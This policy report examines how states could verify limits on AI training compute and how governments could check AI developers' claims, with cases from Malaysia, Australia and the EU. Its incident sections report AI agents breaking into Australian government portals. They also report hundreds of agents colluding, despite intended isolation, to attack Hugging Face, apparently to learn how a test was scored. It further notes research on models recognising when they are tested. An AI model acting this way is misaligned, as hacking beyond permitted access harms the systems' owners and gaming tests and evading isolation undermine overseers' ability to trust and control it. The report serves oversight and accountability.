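No agreement in force limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model, so nobody is verifying one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but President Trump said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Six American companies have signed a White House accord on their own safety controls, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that it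 does not compel them to do anything. In the newspaper commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time.

Methods for verifying limits on training are therefore proposals, without a record of cases like the OPCW's. American export controls on advanced AI chips provide a partial test. The United States has pressed governments in South-east Asia to account for the chips on their territory. The controls are American law rather than a treaty, but a host state faces the same practical problem of finding out what chips it has, where they are and who is using them.

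Researchers concentrate on computing power because it is physical. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building, electricity and cooling. One manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

### Satellite images and electricity

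A government can begin with satellite images, which don't require entering a building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, of which satellite images need the least cooperation. Commercial satellites show details smaller than a metre, such as cooling units, and infrared images show waste heat. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities. A state without image analysts could buy the analysis or get it from an ally.

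A satellite image can show that a large facility exists, but not what its computers are doing. Operators can also hide a site or disguise it as another kind of plant that uses a lot of energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity data is easier for the host state to get, because the grid company already meters large customers. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training, draws up to about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A data centre with 29,000 of them would draw about 40 megawatts. But the same power could run older chips that do about half as much computing per watt, or newer ones that do nearly twice as much, so the same meter reading could reflect amounts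 of compute that differ almost fourfold. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

The power meter becomes much more useful once officials know which chips a site has declared. If an operator declares 5,000 H100s, the site should draw about 7 megawatts, so a reading of 40 megawatts would show that something else was running there. An electrical engineer could notice this without knowing anything about AI.

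### Counting chips on site

In a chip count, inspectors visit a data centre, record the identifier on each chip or server, and compare the list with what the operator declared. They then leave seals or cameras so that the next team can see whether anything has moved. Inspections and seals both have precedents in arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the IAEA uses numbered seals that show tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the methods they describe need years of research first.

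Counting chips takes more patience than expertise. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so 29,000 of them would fill about 3,600 servers, which one team could scan in about 60 hours at a minute each. Inspectors could open a random sample to check that the chips are inside. If one server in 20 lacked its chips, opening 60 would reveal at least one such server about 95% of the time.

Counting chips works only if the inspectors choose which servers to open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that his company had visited a Malaysian data centre in connection with a customer, Megaspeed. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia was not allowed to open certain boxes there and suspended shipments to Megaspeed. International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026)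 reported that Huang had said in October that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. He may have meant a different visit, and he told the senators that his statements were truthful. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Huang said he believed it had not diverted chips to China. But if the operator can keep some boxes closed, neither a company nor a state inspector can confirm that every chip has been counted.

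Malaysia has struggled with an earlier step, identifying whom to inspect. By November 2026 it had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. If the United States supplies it, Malaysia's checks will depend on data from the same government that judges Malaysia's performance.

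The Malaysian government lacked a register and legal powers rather than computer scientists. It plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and imported chips, but ministers do not expect to put a bill to Parliament until 2027. The rule will cover only chips under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). Many operators rent out space and power and may not know who uses the computers. When reporters asked about a local unit of Megaspeed, Johari said he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). By 18 November the authorities were investigating the unit (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

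A count also covers only the chips present on the day it is made. Johari said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had broken American rules by re-exporting, and that he needed shipping manifests before he could act.

Investigators can sometimes use paper records to identify equipment they cannot inspect. In November 2026 Bloomberg journalists found restricted Nvidia equipment in a Shanghai data centre without visiting it. They read loan filings in which a Chinese company had offered a server rack as collateral, and typed its serial number into a public warranty database, which gave the manufacturer and a matching model. The Straits Times carried their account as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Any customs office could do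 the same. But the manufacturer would not tell the journalists who had bought the rack, so they could not establish how it had reached Shanghai.

### From a chip count to a training run

To learn whether a training run broke a limit, an inspector has to convert chips into FLOP:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another.

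A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about ten times the computation Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, utilisation is 40% and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 29,000 chips.

Suppose an inspector has counted 29,000 chips and knows that they ran for 100 days, but can only place utilisation between 20% and 60%. The run could have used anywhere from 0.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the inspector could not tell whether the operator had kept to a limit of 10^26.

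The figure of 10^15 operations a second fits the H100 and its successor, the H200. The US government measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip therefore has about 16,000 TPP, or about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The same chip does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so an agreement would have to specify the number of bits per operation.

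Nvidia's Blackwell chips, no longer the company's newest, are faster than H100s, performing roughly 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. The example run would need fewer than 12,000 of them, which fit in about 160 racks. An inspector who counted 29,000 Blackwells but mistook them for H100s would estimate the run at 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, when the true range is 1.25 to 3.75 × 10^26. Reading the model number correctly therefore matters as much as estimating utilisation, and is far easier.

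An agreement could help inspectors by setting its limit in units they can count, such as chip-days. At 60% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.9 million H100 chip-days, or 19,000 chips for 100 days. The agreement could require any operator above that number to explain what its chips were doing. Many would have an innocent explanation, since companies also use thousands of chips to answer users' questions, so exceeding the number would prompt a closer look rather than count as a violation.

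The new American export rule sets its threshold in hardware units. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would need more than ten years to complete the example run, so the rule covers arrangements far smaller than those needed to train a leading model. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre "cannot or will not" give enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. Treating inability and unwillingness alike is sensible for a seller deciding whether to ship,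 but it would be a poor basis for accusing a host state.

Developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites, so counting chips at one site is not enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. The host state therefore needs a national chip register, and the other parties need one that covers every state with many chips.

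### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location checks could replace some visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least about 37 milliseconds to reply.

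A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little because busy networks also delay signals, so the method is much better at confirming compliance than at establishing a violation. The method also depends on the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

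Host-state officials would need little expertise to read the results, but they would depend on whoever made the chips and ran the servers. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. US congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, a bill that calls for location tracking, to the annual defence legislation, but it had not had a final vote by early December 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

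An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. An analyst interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* repeated a White House statement that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. If so, a location check would have placed the servers in Thailand, but only the data centre's records could have identified the customer.

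### Monitoring traffic between chips

Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of it synchronized. Answering users' questions requires much less traffic between groups of chips. Inspectors could use this difference in two ways, which need very different levels of skill.

The simpler way is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers but would not allow efficient training across groups. In their example, 29,000 chips would form about 226 groups. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without having to see any code. The two researchers think small changes to existing technology would suffice. But the operator would have to accept a data centre that could no longer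 train large models, and experts would have to revise the limit whenever developers found ways to train with less communication.

The more demanding way is to install devices that record network traffic, so that analysts can compare it with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems both in designing suitable devices and in showing from the recorded data that the chips did only the declared work. Power sensors would be easier to install, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that retrofitted meters and bandwidth monitors cannot reveal the content of a computation.

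### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can also repeat part of the training. While training a model, the developer saves copies of it at intervals and gives the verifier a hash value for each copy, as Ukraine did for its files. The hash value doesn't reveal the copy's contents, but it lets the verifier detect any later change to them. The verifier later picks some intervals at random, repeats the declared computation on the declared data from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

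Re-running only a sample of the training reduces the computation needed, but the check still takes many chips. Suppose the developer divides the example run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 10% of them. Re-running ten segments would catch at least one false segment about 65% of the time, and re-running 30 would do so about 96% of the time. Re-running 30 segments would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 3,000 H100s. A state with few chips would have to rent or share them.

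When a verifier reruns the declared code and data, the results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers or order operations differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues say tests are also needed to detect code and data designed to deceive the check. The developer will not hand its model and data to a rival, so the check would have to run in a data centre that both sides had secured together, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

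Re-running the declared work shows that it took place as declared. To rule out other work, the verifier subtracts the declared work from what the chips could have done, a method known as compute accounting. In the example, 29,000 chips over 100 days provide about 70 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove that 80% of them went on answering users, which is the difficult step, about 14 million remain. Even at 60% utilisation, these yield 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

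### Records, people and models

Training records show when a run started, how many chips it used, when it stopped for repairs and how the model improved. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine these records along with code and chip logs, and note that inspecting AI developers would require people with specialised AI expertise. Altered records, or a real log from a different run, could mislead an inexperienced reader.

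Inspectors don't need an AI specialist to compare a chip log with an electricity meter. If the log shows that the chips stood idle for three days and the meter shows full power, something is wrong. Good records could also narrow the range in the example. If they showed utilisation between 35% and 45%, the run would have used between 0.88 and 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP, which still includes the limit. Inspectors can rarely settle cases this close to a threshold, so headquarters should expect some inconclusive reports.

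Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them among the most readily available methods, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. An interviewer also has to know enough to recognise an evasive technical answer.

Few governments can currently demand such records. China's regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. This power applies to companies in China, and no foreign inspector has it.

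Testing the finished model requires the most judgement. A test measures what the model can do, but it is weak evidence of how much compute went into it, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: making sure that the tested model is the one in use, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure the right thing. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, can partly help with the first two. It lets two parties run code that both have approved without either seeing the other's data. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against every state, and it cannot fix a badly designed test. Few governments have their own AI institute, which is an advantage in this kind of testing.

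| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Expertise needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large facility exists; its power use fits or contradicts its declaration | None for images; grid data for power | Low to moderate | Available; used in other fields |
| Counting chips | Number and type of chips at a site on a given day | Entry, and free choice of what to open | Low | Possible now; no agreement provides for it |
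| Location checks | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Cooperation of chip makers | Low to read, high to build | Demonstrated on some chips; US bill pending |
| Limiting or monitoring network traffic | Large-scale training is impractical, or traffic fits the declared work | Equipment inside the data centre | Moderate for limits, high for analysis | Limits need small changes; analysis needs research |
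| Re-running samples | Declared work took place as declared | Code, data and saved models, in a shared secure site | High | Proposed |
| Records and interviews | Dates, scale and purpose of a run | Documents and staff | High for records, moderate for interviews | Methods exist; no international right to use them |
| Testing models | What a model can do | The model itself | Very high | In use, but hard to prove to a rival |

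### Does physical access replace expertise?

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as inspections of data centres, "can often substitute" for technical methods that do not exist yet. This is encouraging for a state with few specialists, but their claim is about technology, and access can only partly substitute for expertise.

Physical inspection substitutes best for technical expertise in locating chips. Inspectors with scanners and cameras can replace a secure location system built into the chip, and they need less training than the people who would design one. Inspectors can also check the network limits by examining cables instead of reading code.

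Verification by a state with few AI specialists fails once its inspectors have to judge what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the code would make it easier to classify a data centre's work from measurements such as power use. This access removes the need for some advanced instruments, but someone then has to read the code. Without people who can do that, the investigating state might learn nothing from the code, even if the host state gave it full access to the site and its files.

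Advanced devices might require less expertise from an ordinary inspector than access does. A sealed monitor that reported only whether the traffic matched the declaration would need no interpretation, but the state would have to trust whoever designed it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that competent states could vet one another's equipment and code. A government without specialists could not take part and would have to accept somebody else's assurance.

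The two MIRI researchers assume strong political will and say their subject is how the United States and China could check each other. Both countries have plenty of AI specialists, unlike many of the smaller states that host foreign-owned data centres.

### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues assessed how well states could verify five families of agreements, both today and after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the five years. They cannot verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies today, but might be able to by then. For AI-enabled weapons, verification would improve only from very limited to limited.

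These findings deserve some weight because the study deliberately made the problem hard. It assumes that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may cover even that work. The proposed solution combines inspected hardware in each data centre with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design and install, but new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

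No government has announced an effort on that scale, so the five years have not started. If states began in 2027, rules on data centres would become verifiable around 2032, and by then chips and training methods may have changed a good deal. Other experts are less confident. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

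The reports are also less independent than they look. Scher co-wrote both the Oxford study and the MIRI report. Miles Brundage, another AI policy researcher, contributed to the Oxford and RAND papers, and the MIRI, RAND and Oxford lead authors all took part in the discussion that informed the UN brief. Their agreement that verification is feasible is therefore weaker evidence than separate estimates would be, and none of the reports includes a test of a full system against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the methods. A trial in one working data centre, with inspectors from a state that has few specialists, would also show how much of the work such inspectors could do themselves.

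## Can governments check AI developers' claims themselves today?

A few governments can test a finished AI model if the developer gives them access. No government has publicly shown that it can find out what a developer's systems do inside the company without relying on the company's records. Australia faced this limit in September 2026, when the American company OpenAI told it about a break-in that had happened 12 weeks earlier.

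### Who can test a model

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most capable public body of this kind. The government started it in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes it as the "world's largest and best-funded team" in its field, which is plausible, though it is an employer's claim about itself.

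On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had passed its hardest test of hacking ability, a simulated company network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's experts had planned to use it for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time, in 5 hours and 18 minutes and for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Tests go out of date so quickly that a government can't simply buy one and keep using it.

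The simulated network had no human defenders, and the tested models lacked the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. OpenAI said that the institute had examined a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter protections. Other governments have to rely on OpenAI's account of how the two versions differ. The institute published its findings two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The institute's researchers study whether models recognise when they are being tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If a model does, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

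No British law obliges a developer to submit a model to the institute. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements, which the Commerce Department told it in 2025 to seek. Congress had allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists, and it can demand information by law. China's AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, links existing universities and institutes.

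Australia's institute is newer. The Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe* gives the institute's role as monitoring and testing AI, sharing information and advising existing regulators, which keep their own responsibilities. The government had already dropped a plan for ten mandatory rules on AI. It also scrapped a promised expert advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 searching for members, according to the Australian news site Region (2026).

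| Body | Size or money | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2026); initial £100 million | None; developers agree to tests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | None of its own; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Documents, information and access to models, with fines |
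| China's association and regulators | Existing universities and institutes | Regulators may inspect AI services offered to the Chinese public |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Opened in 2026 | Advises regulators, who have their own powers |

Most states have no AI safety institute or similar body. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine states and the European Union. Counting all 27 EU members as served by the AI Office, and adding China and India, which have their own bodies, gives 37 states. That leaves 156 of the 193 UN members without one. A few of the 156 may have opened an institute since then, but some of the 37 have institutes with little more than a name and a small budget.

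### What Australia could establish on its own

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent, a model that can act on computers by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI has said the agent accessed no personal health records.

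The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. The table draws on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and on HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* for the September meeting.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
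| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister without raising it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its server has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
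| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI told it where to look. That was a reasonable pace, but a flaw shows only that somebody could have entered. Australia needed OpenAI's account to learn that an OpenAI model had done so, and why. The agency has analysts working around the clock, but they had apparently noticed nothing in June.

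At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". This is worrying for other governments, because even a simple attack could escape a well-staffed agency. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

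Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) had already conceded that the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI has since reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time while they train. The quicker report is evidence that OpenAI's practice improved, but Australia still learned of the intrusion from the company.

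### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, noticed an attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken in between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

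METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then examined the case, as did Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking ability, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says less specifically that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

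Hugging Face's quicker detection does not prove that its security staff are better than Services Australia's, because hundreds of agents are much easier to notice than one. Hugging Face's own systems revealed the break-in, but identifying the agents and explaining their behaviour required the developer's records. A government with good server logs could also detect a break-in, but it would need the developer's cooperation for the rest.

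OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Australia might still not know about the Medicare portal breach.

### Who supplies the records

OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Later that month, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company's account included credentials that a model had retrieved. An early review can be wrong without anyone being dishonest, but Australia could only have caught the mistake by using its own records of what had left the server. An agency that deletes its logs after 60 days would have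 had none left from 19 June when the email arrived 83 days later. Keeping logs for a year, like freezing blood samples for later testing, requires little expertise.

Few states could repeat OpenAI's search. In the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated chips and spending more than US$500,000 a day. Twenty days of that spending would use up the $10 million that Congress allowed the American testing centre's predecessor in 2024. OpenAI's models help with the review, so a government relying on the result is trusting both the company's records and its systems for reading them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, and probably few of them could check what it told them.

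Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how often such a search would miss a real break-in. If an Australian official had thought there was a 20% chance of a break-in, and the search would find nine in ten, Orr's answer should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the search would find only half, the chance is still 11%. Australia can't measure the miss rate on its own, but it could ask Anthropic to let an outsider plant known incidents among the transcripts and see how many the search finds, much as the OPCW tests laboratories.

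The government is considering a duty to report AI incidents, and both companies told the committee they would welcome one. A legal deadline would remove the discretion that OpenAI used in August. It would not help with incidents that a developer fails to notice or chooses to hide, so the state would still need its own logs and someone to read them.

Some Australian security agencies want developers to train models in Australia to give the government "access and influence". Local data centres would bring the companies' equipment within reach of Australian courts and inspectors. But Malaysia has dozens of data centres, and its government still could not say who was importing the chips, so hosting data centres helps only if the government also has legal powers and the staff to use them.

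### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month the White House accord encouraged companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. All of this is voluntary. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, noted that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have or who they would report to.

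Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. This access goes well beyond testing a finished model, and it might have exposed an incident like the one in Australia, which involved an unreleased model. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that those doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture may still do the job honestly, but a foreign government would have to take that on trust. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

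By mid-October, six METR researchers also had employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped the arrangement would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is right that six people have to choose what to look at. They can still find serious problems, but a report from them that mentions none is weak evidence that there are none.

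A separate METR review, published on 5 November, drew on interviews with Anthropic's researchers and on internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

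Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, since publishing the details could increase the danger that METR was writing about, but it does not rule out giving the full version in confidence to a government with staff who can understand it.

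The company also decides what follows from such a report. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood under that policy.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to do so.

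### What the European Union can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the maker of a general-purpose AI model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

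The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the previous section's example run, poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay. Australia had no comparable right to be told in August, when OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal but the government did not.

These powers have gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. The agent that entered the Australian portal ran on an unreleased model, so it is unclear whether the Act would have required a report if the portal had been in Europe. Fines for misleading answers deter only companies that expect to be caught. That makes the Commission's power to send experts more important, provided it can find experts who do not depend on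 the developers for work.

### Can private auditors stand in for the state?

The case for private auditors is mainly practical. METR and Faculty, the Accenture business that leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, already employ people who can read a training log, whereas most governments would need years to recruit such people. Companies can admit private auditors by contract without waiting for a law. Governments already accept similar arrangements, since the OPCW depends on laboratories it doesn't own.

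The OPCW chooses the laboratories it uses and can catch their mistakes with control samples, whereas an AI developer chooses its own evaluator, usually pays it, supplies the records and can cut passages from the published report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because evaluators need somebody to pay for their work. If only developers pay, an evaluator that reports too much may lose its main customer.

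Another difference is that the bank examiners in Krell's comparison work for public authorities that can compel a bank to open its books and can act on what they find. An embedded evaluator who discovers a violation can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but cannot order anyone to stop.

Private auditors can therefore do much of the work and provide most of the technical skill, but they need a state's authority behind them. The state could choose the auditor, have developers pay into a common fund instead of paying the auditor directly, and receive the unredacted report. It could also require the auditor to list what it asked for and did not get, what it had no time to examine, and which claims rest only on the company's word. An official without AI training could use that list to see which of the developer's claims nobody had checked.

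## Is it better to build capacity in each state or to share it?

Sharing laboratory analysis usually costs states less than each building its own laboratory. But each state still needs its own people to reach a site first, keep the records and understand the results. National laboratories take a long time to build and are easy to lose. Algeria's needed ten years to earn an OPCW designation and was off the list of designated laboratories within 20 months.

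### Algeria's laboratory

In 2014 Algeria asked the OPCW to help its gendarmerie's forensic institute become a designated laboratory. The OPCW (2024) reports that its experts assessed the institute and wrote an action plan. Algerian chemists took courses and held fellowships at VERIFIN, Finland's designated laboratory. In 2023 the European Union paid for a partnership with the German armed forces' laboratory, under a programme in which paired laboratories exchange staff.

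The OPCW recorded that the institute got a D in its 2021 proficiency test, took the next one as an unrated trial, and then scored a B and two A's. These scores met the rule for designation, and the OPCW announced the designation on 18 July 2024. Algeria's ambassador, Salima Abdelhak, said that Africa "has now its own Designated Laboratory".

In its next test, the institute identified seven of eight chemicals and got a B (OPCW, 2025, results published in March). In the test after that, it identified and documented six of seven but also reported a chemical that was not there. In August, the OPCW (2025) gave it an F, the rating for any false positive. The institute did not take the following test and was missing from the list of 23 March 2026.

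It therefore lost its place between 13 and 20 months after gaining it. The list doesn't include a reason, but it was probably the F. Without the false positive, the institute would have got another B, leaving it with one A and two B's in its last three tests, which still would not have met the rule.

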